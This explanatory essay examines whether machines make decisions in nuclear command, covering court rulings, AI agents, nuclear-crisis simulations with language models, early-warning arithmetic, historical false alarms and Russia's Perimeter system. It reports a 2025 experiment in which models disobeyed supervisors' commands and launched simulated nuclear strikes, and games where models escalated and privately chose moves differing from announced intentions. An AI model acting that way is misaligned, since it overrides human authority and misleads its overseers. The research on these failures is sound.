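Courts have had to rule on what counts as a decision in more ordinary disputes. In Australia, Joseph Pintarich owed the Tax Office about A$1.16 million, of which about $335,000 was interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. After some phone calls, a tax officer keyed details into a computer template, which generated a letter dated December 2014. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. The officer sent the letter without reading it. Pintarich paid in full on the agreed date. In 2016 the office refused to cancel most of the interest, and Pintarich argued that it had already decided to do so and could not decide again.

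In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia read the letter as Pintarich had, as an offer to settle both the tax and the interest, but two of them ruled against him. They held that making a decision generally involves a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had never considered whether to cancel the interest, and he wrongly believed he lacked the power to cancel so much. The result, according to the Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Computer-generated letters and the law* (2019), was that taxpayers could not rely on a machine-generated letter if no mental decision lay behind it.

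Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that decisions usually involve a mental process, but pointed out that people can decide without explicit thought and that a decision can differ from what its maker intended. Judges have a "slip rule" for correcting accidental errors in their own decisions, which would make little sense if an unintended decision were not a decision. According to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, he warned that if a decision required a matching mental process, officials could disown what they had put in writing by saying that they had been thinking something different. He also found it artificial that the Tax Office could treat the letter's payment arrangement as binding but the part about interest as having no effect. The Tax Institute (2018), a professional body, reported that the High Court refused to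 hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it had too little prospect of success.

The majority in effect made authorisation depend on judgement, at least for this power, while Kerr thought the official act could be enough. Neither side suggested that the template had decided anything, so the case is about what happens when a person doesn't think and is of little help in determining whether a machine can think.

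Five years later the EU's highest court ruled very differently on a machine's output. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses mathematical and statistical methods to calculate how likely someone is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and broadly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that it only sent information to its partners, who made the actual decisions. This is almost exactly the claim that AI processes information while people decide.

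EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) recounts that the German court that referred the case worried about a gap in this protection. If the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

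The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself automated decision-making if a lender "draws strongly" on it in granting or refusing a contract (quoted by the law firm Michalsons). According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the German court's account that an insufficient score almost always led lenders to refuse. They then sent the case back to the German court, which still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's refusal (MediaLaws, *The Schufa ruling*).

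Neither ruling binds a military command, since one interprets a power in Australian tax law and the other a data protection law that does not cover national security. Some of the reasoning still applies. In the SCHUFA ruling, the lender's reliance on a score mattered more than who formally signed the refusal. One could look for similar reliance at a warning centre by checking how often officers depart from what the software displays. Lenders handle enough applications to make a pattern easy to see, but officers hardly ever face an apparent nuclear attack, so the evidence would have to come mostly from exercises and false alarms. The EU's rules also serve a different purpose, which is to help a borrower obtain an explanation and contest the result. People targeted by a nuclear missile will have no opportunity to do either.

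Pintarich is hard to apply to launch orders. On the majority's reasoning, nobody had decided to launch anything in the exercise where STRATCOM relayed a practice order as real, and a court could say so afterwards. But crews who receive an order have to act within minutes on its codes and format, so in practice they follow something closer to Kerr's view, in which the outward act counts.

### A thermostat, an image classifier and an AI agent

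A thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. This is selection between two options by a fixed rule. It involves no judgement, because the householder weighed warmth against the gas bill when setting the temperatures. The thermostat has no authority either. Dennett put thermostats at the simplest end of the same scale as people, but describing one as wanting a warm room adds almost nothing to what we can predict from its instruction leaflet.

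A trained image classifier also selects, although its options are descriptions instead of actions. Given a satellite photograph, it might calculate a score of 0.62 for "missile launcher", 0.30 for "lorry" and 0.08 for "neither", and output the label with the highest score. Engineers make a judgement about risk when they choose how high a score must be before the program alerts anyone, although some people would hesitate to call the label itself a decision. The label has no official effect unless an organisation treats it as settling what happens next, as the lenders did with SCHUFA's scores.

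An AI agent is a harder case. It consists of a language model and an ordinary program that lets the model use other software, and it works in a loop. Suppose an officer asks an agent to find out why a radar station has stopped reporting:

1. The officer types in the goal, and the program passes it to the model with a list of the available tools.
2. The model generates a plan, such as checking the station's log, comparing it with a neighbouring station's, and then drafting a repair request.
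3. The model generates an action, which is just text that names a tool and what to do with it. The program reads this text and runs the search of the log.
4. The program adds the result to the text so far. The log shows a power failure.
5. The model receives the longer text and generates a new plan. It drops the comparison and looks for the nearest spare generator instead.

The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or cost. The model only generates text, but the program turns that text into actions, and each action changes what the model receives next.

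An agent therefore selects all the time, often among options that nobody listed in advance. The thermostat's designer could write down everything it will ever do, but the officer who started the agent may not know that it has looked for a generator until the report arrives.

Whether the agent also judges depends on which philosopher one follows. Its plan changed in response to a reason, the power failure, and treating it as wanting to get the radar working is a good way to predict its next step. Dennett would count both facts in its favour. Smith would answer that the agent doesn't care whether the radar works and would have handled an invented log the same way. Some agents do cross-check suspicious data, which weakens Smith's point about the log but not his point about caring.

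Authorisation depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent can only draft the repair request, the officer authorises it by sending it. If the agent can send the request itself and the depot treats it as an order, then the armed forces have given the agent's output official effect, presumably in the officer's name. A law can do this explicitly, as Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 does by treating certain decisions by a computer program as decisions of the regulator. A legislature could in theory do the same for a weapon, so mathematics does not restrict authorisation to humans.

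An agent may exceed its limits even when permission is withheld. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on twelve language models in simulated settings, in which models sometimes disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, selecting an action without authorisation.

### Simulated nuclear crises between language models

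Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known experiment on how AI models behave in a nuclear crisis. He told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that strategists already use these models for advice (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The roughly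 30 options ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The program revealed both actions at once, moved territory between the two sides and started the next turn.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for use on or near a battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened strategic strikes on the other's homeland. The models differed considerably.

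| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% of games | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game) |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both through simulated accidents) |

No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game it played against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories in which they appeared.

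The models also produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of which reads like a Cold War textbook, with passages on credibility, reputation and closing windows of opportunity. In one game against itself, Claude described a dangerous escalation but still chose a large nuclear campaign, because if it backed down "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". GPT-5.2 described its own nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini threatened the other side's cities and wrote that "we either win together or perish together".

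This looks like judgement as defined above, with reasons on both sides and a course of action that follows from them. It is unclear, though, whether the models acted *because* of what they wrote. Payne made them write their assessments before choosing, and found that Claude's actions matched its stated limit of threats but no all-out war. But GPT-5.2 often described accurately how its restraint was losing it the game, and then stayed restrained. Payne suspects that training on human ratings had given it a strong preference against escalation, though he can't prove this from outside the company. The mismatch shows that one shouldn't take the written reasons at face value, but not that GPT-5.2 had no judgement, since people also give reasons that don't explain their behaviour.

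Critics have focused on the rules of the game. In Payne's simulation, any nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of triggering an accident, which replaced it with an action one to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a LessWrong post, points out that accidents could only make an action more severe, and that they happened 46 times. They caused two of the three all-out wars. In those two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and a campaign of tactical strikes, and the program replaced them with all-out war.

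The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and enough territory won the game. These rules make it less surprising that no model made concessions. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and dramatic, which probably encouraged some of Gemini's talk about its useful reputation for madness. Payne replies that the models played both roles and kept their distinct styles.

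The 95% figure is also easy to misread because it is a share of games, not moves. Games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 moves in total. If each move had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be 1 − 0.9³¹, or about 96%. A model could therefore avoid nuclear weapons on nine moves out of ten and still produce Payne's result.

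*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) objects to treating such games as evidence about human crises, which Payne partly hoped to learn about. It also suggests that models escalate because they learn from published strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat, and because governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. A model trained on that material would have learned the exaggerated threats but not the doubts governments keep private.

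League and Dawson suspect the game's design more than the models' training. In their own simulation, models played two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. The countries found ways out of the crisis, even after the analysts gave one of them additional tactical weapons. But when the analysts told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models began using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson admit that this is weak evidence because they ran each version only a few times. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the menu. If they are right, the person who writes the agent's goal makes a large part of the decision before the crisis starts.

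Rivera and colleagues (2024) had already found a tendency to escalate in games with older models. Researchers have since more often changed Payne's design than repeated it. The largest later test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), replaced the games with single questions. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, in versions with different countries and wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose threats much more often, 8% to 22% of the time depending on the model. A model that advises a government could therefore do harm by making threats seem routine, even if it almost never recommends a strike.

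The same model often gave different answers to the same question. It gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Some variation was inevitable because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the output. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%), which may reflect real differences between the two countries' strategies.

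The effect of language is harder to justify. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave models a game in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The instructions, which were meant to be equivalent in all four languages, stated that the model's leaders expected it to win and ruled out retaliation. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, although the strategic arguments were the same.

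If judgement means choosing a course of action because of the reasons for it, then changing an answer when the reasons stay the same is evidence that a machine lacks judgement. The strength of that evidence depends on how consistent people are, and the benchmark has no human answers for comparison. Officers might also contradict themselves if they were asked the same question five times with no memory of their earlier answers.

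## How an early-warning calculation contains a judgement about risk

A missile-warning program processes information, but someone has to decide how likely an attack must be before the program reports one. That threshold depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed attack, which satellites and radar can't measure. The program therefore applies somebody's judgement about which mistake is worse when it turns sensor readings into a warning.

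### The alarm rule

Suppose a warning system can either report an attack or stay silent. Let p be the probability that an attack is under way, given the sensor data. Let F be the harm from acting on a false alarm and M the harm from missing a real attack, where harm can be of any kind. Assume that a correct report or a correct silence adds no harm.

A report is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Silence is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M. Reporting is the better option when

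(1 − p) × F < p × M

Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M). Dividing by F + M then gives the rule, which is to report an attack when

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold is 99 / (99 + 1) = 0.99. If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. The rule uses only the ratio of the two harms, so nobody has to put a number on how bad nuclear war would be. Anyone who sets a threshold has in effect chosen a ratio, whether or not they thought about it.

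### The same sensor with different verdicts

The probability p depends on both the sensor and the prior, which is the probability of an attack before any signal arrives. A hypothetical warning system might catch 99% of attacks and give a false signal in 1 of every 1,000 quiet periods, where a period could be an hour or a day.

In peacetime the prior might be 1 in 100,000. Out of 10 million periods, 100 would contain an attack, and the system would catch 99 of them. The other 9,999,900 periods would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore 99 / (99 + 10,000), or about 1%.

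In a severe crisis, the prior probability of an attack might be 1 in 100. Out of 100,000 periods, 1,000 would contain an attack, and the system would detect 990 of them. The 99,000 periods without an attack would produce 99 false signals. The probability that a signal indicates a real attack would then be 990 / (990 + 99), or about 91%.

| Prior probability of attack | Probability after an alarm | Report at a threshold of 0.5? | Report at a threshold of 0.99? |
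|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | No | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.8% | No, just | No |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | Yes | No |
| 1 in 10 | 99.1% | Yes | Yes |

The sensor and its software are identical in every row. With a threshold of 0.5, the system reports an attack in the crisis but not in peacetime, while with a threshold of 0.99 it reports no attack in either case.

A second sensor can greatly change the estimated probability of an attack. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the first sensor, fails independently of it, and should be able to detect the missiles by now. If the radar also reports an attack in peacetime, the probability rises from 1% to about 91%. If it detects nothing during the crisis, the probability falls from 91% to about 9%. These figures would be badly wrong if one fault could affect both sensors.

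### Who chooses the numbers

A designer might set the threshold during testing, perhaps to stop false tracks from overwhelming the operators. A commander who tells the staff to expect an attack raises their prior probability of one, even if nobody writes down a number.

A government's nuclear policy and forces affect how serious a false alarm or a missed attack would be. According to the National Security Archive, a directive by Ronald Reagan included launch-on-warning (firing before the enemy's warheads land) in the criteria for war planning to keep Moscow "uncertain". A false alarm is more dangerous under that policy, because leaders may act on it before they can find the mistake. A missed attack is less serious for Britain or France, whose hidden submarines could still retaliate, than for a country that relies on missiles in silos.

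A trained model can also contain a prior that nobody chose on purpose. Missiles are rare among the things sensors detect, so a model trained on a realistic mixture could be right almost every time by never reporting one. Engineers often avoid this by training on equal numbers of missiles and harmless objects, which makes the prior one half. A model trained this way would give the invented sensor's alarm a score of 990/991, or 99.9%, even though the true probability of a missile in peacetime would still be about 1%.

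A judgement about how bad each mistake is can get into the model in the same way. Unless engineers specify otherwise, training usually penalises a missed missile as much as a false alarm. If the program then reports whichever of the two labels scores higher, it is using the 0.5 threshold, although perhaps nobody on the project thinks the two mistakes are equally bad.

These choices are hard to find afterwards in a model whose results even its builders often cannot explain. Engineers who know the mixture of training examples can correct the scores for a different prior, but they need a good estimate of it. Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that people can recognise a bad output only if they can check it against the truth.

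Nuclear warning offers few chances to check estimated probabilities against experience. To be 95% confident that false signals occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 quiet periods, testers would need about 3,000 such periods without a false signal. If each period is a day, that takes more than eight years. Showing with the same confidence that the daily risk of attack is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 days without an attack, or more than 800 years, and world politics would have to stay the same throughout.

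### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

American warning systems produced at least five false alarms between October 1979 and June 1980. In the first, on 3 October, an Air Force system reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, a military aide in the White House, got a call about it at four in the morning. He later told his boss, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the call had made him wonder how to use the remaining "four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). With so little time, officers may have to act before a second sensor can confirm or contradict the first.

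The best-known alarm came on 9 November 1979, when data from a simulated attack got into NORAD's live warning display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded a report on it from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the warning satellites and radars were working normally and detected no missiles. Officers began to notice the discrepancy within about a minute and concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real.

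By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD had launched ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered the nuclear forces to a higher state of alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown wrote less than two weeks after the event and had access to the military's records, but he also wanted to show that the system had worked.

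Lin thinks an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken this incident for a real attack. A realistic exercise, he argues, supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so only someone who could look beyond those data would realise the warning was false. Brown's report suggests that this depends on where engineers connect the AI. If it received only the data sent to the NORAD display, Lin is probably right. An AI with a direct feed from the satellites and radars would have had the same contradictory evidence as the officers, and a fairly simple rule could have made it discount the display.

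The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's reports to Carter, traces the alarms of 1980 to a different cause, a small computer that prepared NORAD's messages for other command centres. The computer should have sent a string of zeros when there was no attack, but it began replacing some of them with 2s. On 28 May a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Everyone recognised the fault and took no action.

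On 3 June SAC's display showed 2 missiles and then 200, while the other command centres saw none. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Ten minutes later the Pentagon war room's display also showed 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly already landed. The sensors had detected nothing, so NORAD reported that there was no attack, and SAC ended its alert after about half an hour. Engineers added a program to catch the same error, but three days later it failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

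SAC started its bombers' engines even when it knew that the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would be easy targets. This is sensible under the alarm rule. Suppose that losing the bombers would be 999 times as bad as starting their engines unnecessarily. The threshold would be 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.1%, so even a 1% chance of attack would justify starting them. The threshold for firing missiles should be far higher, because nobody can undo a mistaken launch. A warning that justifies starting engines can therefore be much too weak to justify firing missiles.

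After the June alarms, the Pentagon made this distinction explicit by requiring NORAD's commander to determine that the country was under attack before the forces went beyond basic precautions. Brown worried both that officers would act on a false alarm and that repeated false alarms would lead them to ignore a real warning.

Brzezinski nearly woke President Carter during one of these alarms. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff, recalls that Odom woke Brzezinski to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom told him that other warning systems had detected no launches. The Archive dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to June 1980.

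Brown fairly credited "human safeguards" with preventing disaster, but the officers judged correctly largely because they had sensor readings that had not passed through the faulty computer. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured, according to the National Security Archive. He argues that officials might have reacted more dangerously if relations with Moscow had been in crisis or the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. In the terms of the example, a crisis would have raised the prior, and during a missile test the other sensors would have detected launches instead of showing none.

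### Petrov and Putin's algorithm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre that monitored the Soviet Union's warning satellites. Its computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellite had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

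David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov, describes Petrov's reasoning in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Petrov had learned to expect a massive American attack, so an attack with only five missiles made little sense to him. He also distrusted the system, which was new and had been having problems. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits Petrov, who doubted the warning, with stopping Soviet retaliation. That probably goes too far, because his job was to assess the warning and he could not order a launch. If he had reported the attack as real, his superiors and the country's leaders would still have had to decide what to do, with very little time left.

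Vladimir Putin told the story on 1 October 2026 at the Valdai Club, an annual discussion forum. The Russian television channel Zvezda quoted him as saying that "any algorithm" would have classified the five launches as unambiguous grounds for a retaliatory strike before the missiles landed. An experienced officer instead suspected a fault, and was right. Life.ru quoted Putin as adding that people cannot match a machine's speed, but they have intuition and can make non-obvious decisions that turn out to be the only correct ones.

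Putin was right that the Soviet software classified the signal as a missile launch, but his claim about any algorithm is false. In the invented example, a program with a threshold of 0.99 would not have issued a warning even in the crisis.

Programmers could also have included Petrov's main reason for doubt, which was that the system showed only five missiles. The crisis case had 990 real alarms and 99 false ones. Suppose that 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with as few as five missiles, but 1 in 10 false alarms would show so few. That leaves 9.9 real alarms and 9.9 false ones, so the probability of an attack drops from 91% to 50%. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that the odds had been about 50-50. If he thought so at the time, his report makes sense only if he considered a false alarm at least as bad as a missed attack.

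Other people in Moscow might have chosen different numbers. The World quotes a declassified American report that concluded Soviet leaders believed the United States might be preparing a nuclear first strike. With a prior of 1 in 10, the same calculation gives a probability of attack of about 92%, even after allowing for the small number of missiles. A program that used that prior and treated a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad would have reported an attack, as Putin predicted. Soviet planners also feared a strike on the country's leadership, which might need only a few missiles, so a rule that dismissed small attacks would also have been risky.

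Putin's argument is stronger for false alarms whose causes designers have not imagined. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. If designers underestimate how often such false alarms happen, p will be too high however carefully they set the threshold. Petrov could use what he knew about the satellites' history to doubt the whole system. A program can include an estimate of the chance that its sensors are faulty, but someone has to supply that estimate, and it is likely to be poor for a new system.

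However, the incident is weak evidence that human intuition is generally better. Petrov is famous because he was right, and an officer with the same instincts could have dismissed a real attack. Nobody knows how often other officers in his position would have reported an attack.

In the same speech, Putin said that AI in both civilian and military uses already sometimes "itself makes a decision" based on its own understanding of what is expedient. The newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta printed this as a direct quotation, and the Russian verb makes clear that he meant a decision rather than a solution. Putin therefore doesn't accept that AI only processes information. In a simple warning program, though, the machine's "own" understanding of what is expedient would be a threshold that somebody had set.

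### The reply that a person chose the rule

Someone who believes that people make every decision could accept this arithmetic and reply that, as with the thermostat, whoever set the rule made the decision.

This works well for SAC's rule about starting engines. Commanders knew that the warnings could be false, and they decided in advance to accept the consequences of a needless start. The computer's display triggered the rule, but the commanders had already weighed the risks. Careful planning in peacetime may even produce a better rule than an officer could devise in two minutes.

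Still, a designer who chooses a rule does not judge the case in which someone later applies it. A designer who sets a prior in a quiet year has not considered whether an attack is likely during next year's crisis. If the program keeps the old prior, it may underestimate the danger. If it updates the prior automatically from intelligence reports, the designer has chosen only the updating method and may not know what number it will produce.

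The reply is even weaker when several people each supply part of the rule. One engineer may balance the training examples so that the model learns properly, another may leave the penalties at their default values, and an officer may later adopt the program because it did well in tests. Each made a choice, but perhaps none considered how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing an attack. The finished program still applies an answer to that question every time it reports an attack or doesn't report one.

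## Automatic, automated and autonomous systems

A program that detects an attack may only warn an officer, or it may fire a missile without waiting for the officer. Military writers use three easily confused words to describe how much a person still has to do. An automatic system completes its task with no human action once someone has started it. In an automated system, machines do much of the work but a person still has to act. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

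"Automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" do not mean AI. A landmine is automatic, and many landmines contain no electronics. A language model that drafts repair orders for an officer to send is AI inside an automated system. A program that sorts satellite photographs can be advanced AI without controlling anything.

### Karakayev on launch orders

Colonel General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, calls the system that delivers launch orders automated but not automatic. He had drawn this distinction by November 2023, when Oleg Shakirov surveyed Russian writing on the subject in the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). According to Knowt's study notes on that survey, Karakayev also rejected the idea that better AI would make the forces' duty crews unnecessary.

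His wording follows an old engineering convention. The 1990 Soviet state standard GOST 34.003 defines an automated system as consisting of both staff and the equipment that automates their work.

Writers outside the profession often swap "automatic" and "automated". DefenceTalk's *Strategic Missile Forces upgrade command and control systems* quotes an interview in which Karakayev spoke of fourth-generation "automated" control systems. *Nowy system dowodzenia RWSN* (2011), in the Polish magazine Altair, called what seems to be the same equipment an "automatic" command system. Readers of the Polish article could reasonably have concluded that Russia had taken people out of the command chain.

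Some Russian specialists object to calling automated command systems AI even when they run on simple algorithms. Vasily Burenok, who led the defence ministry's main research institute for military AI, complained that this was a "fashionable tendency". The NATO Defense College, which reviewed his article, notes that he separates automation from "intellectualization", by which Russian writers mean adding machine learning and similar techniques. In his view, an army could automate its whole command system without using any AI.

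Karakayev's label also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A chain of ten steps is automated if a person has to act at one of them, even if the other nine are automatic. If his statement is accurate, no launch order goes out unless somebody gives it. But the statement doesn't show where in the chain people act or how much they have to consider.

### Machines track and people confirm

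Russian accounts of missile warning describe a similar division of work between equipment and staff. In March 2022 the warning system detected a North Korean missile launch. Sergey Suchkov, who headed the main warning centre, said the equipment had established that there was a launch, but "the final decision on the validity of the launch" came from the staff after they had analysed the missile's flight (quoted in Shakirov's survey).

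The decision Suchkov describes is a factual judgement about whether the launch was real. His example shows that staff make this judgement when a missile poses little threat to Russia and they have time to analyse it. The example is weaker evidence of how much they could contribute during an attack that would reach Moscow within half an hour.

The Don-2N radar near Moscow, which guides the city's missile defences, can track more than 100 complex ballistic targets automatically. An operator still has to press a button to launch the interceptors, according to Knowt, so the tracking is automatic while the defence as a whole is automated. Yury Anoshko, who runs a radar company, favours a similar division between machine and human tasks. He accepts AI for calculations and for finding faults in radar stations, but wants people to make any decision based on warning data because a software error could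 have irreversible consequences, and he cited the film *Terminator* as a warning.

The missile forces seem to allow machines more autonomy in guarding their bases. Knowt's notes describe Dym-2, a remote-controlled gun system with thermal cameras at some launch sites, as able to operate either under human control or autonomously. It is unclear whether it can open fire in autonomous mode. If it can, Russia could have an autonomous weapon protecting missiles whose launch orders are only automated.

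### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union built Perimeter because its planners feared an attack that would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. Western writers usually call it the "Dead Hand". Strictly, according to Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, the Dead Hand is a whole approach to nuclear command, and Perimeter is one of several communication systems within it. Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, describes a sequence like this:

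1. The early-warning system detects an attack, and the leaders issue a "preliminary command". This launches nothing, but it makes it possible to transmit a launch order.
2. Reserve command posts wait for the launch order from the central command post.
3. If they lose contact with the leadership and have positive confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, they can issue the order themselves.
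4. Command missiles, which carry radio equipment instead of warheads, fly over the country and broadcast the order.
5. The silo-based missiles that have survived launch automatically, without their crews going through the launch procedures.

Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed former Soviet officials for Wired in 2009, wrote that the system's means of detecting explosions included seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. In his account, the system would shut itself down if it still had contact with the General Staff and detected no further signs of attack for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour.

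Perimeter entered service in January 1985, according to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, a newsletter by the exiled Russian opposition figure Khodorkovsky (2026). The first command missiles were in silos, and mobile ones followed. In 2016, Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, listed a division at Yur'ya that had only command missiles.

The officers in a reserve command post normally have no authority to order a nuclear launch. They gain it when the leaders have issued the preliminary command, nuclear explosions have occurred and communication lines have failed. Soviet planners therefore used a rule to determine who could authorise a launch, and left the officers to give the order.

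### A launch rule without AI

Perimeter would need very little extra technology to work without those officers. In automatic mode, its rule would be:

launch order = preliminary command AND explosions detected AND contact lost

Each of the three conditions is either true or false, so there are eight combinations, and only one produces a launch order. An engineer could have built this logic in 1960 with a few electrical relays. The version with a crew adds a fourth condition, that an officer gives the order. Of the 16 resulting combinations, still only one leads to a launch.

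This rule does not learn, predict or weigh anything. Detecting a nuclear explosion is harder, since someone has to choose how strong a tremor or pressure wave must be to count as one, but ordinary rules can handle that too. A state could therefore remove human judgement from the last stage of a nuclear launch without using anything that Burenok would call AI.

Whether Moscow ever did so is disputed. Bruce Blair made the system public, drawing on Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. Yarynich later made clear that people in a protected command post took the final decision. Oleg Belyakov, a Communist Party official responsible for the defence industry, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was getting too little attention. Under that proposal, the leaders would have switched to automatic mode when war seemed imminent and told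 the adversary that they had. Khodorkovsky and Podvig take the complaint as evidence that the Soviet Union had not adopted the idea.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who wrote in a veterans' newspaper that the country's leaders now had the means to retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" mode. Khalin had worked on Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to help modernise it, so he was in a position to know what the equipment could do. His article doesn't show that anyone has ever switched the automatic mode on, and Podvig says the capability already existed in the 1980s.

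According to Knowt's summary, Stefanovich also considers a fully automated retaliatory strike technically feasible. He believes people currently keep control, but that giving machines the authority in advance could be considered again if relations between the nuclear powers deteriorated quickly.

### The bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen

In September 2026 the Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published documents about a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The Soviet Union began building the bunker in 1982. Procurement records showed large deliveries of construction materials between 2018 and 2024, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear-weapons expert, told the journalists that the Dead Hand appeared to be undergoing a massive modernisation, which he attributed to Russian worries about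 growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence in Norway, linked the modernisation to American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran.

Some coverage said that Russia had reactivated the system. Podvig objected that Russia had never deactivated it, and The Insider put his objection in the headline of *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026). He agrees that the bunker has been significantly upgraded but sees no sign that the principles of Russian nuclear command have changed. The documents support him on this point, because records of building materials can show that a bunker has grown but not who or what gives the order inside it. He also argues that nuclear powers normally want command posts that can survive an attack, and that this is only one of several.

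Podvig also doubts that the last human step matters much. If an officer deep inside a mountain turns a key whenever a red light comes on, he asks, how different is that from wiring the light to the key?

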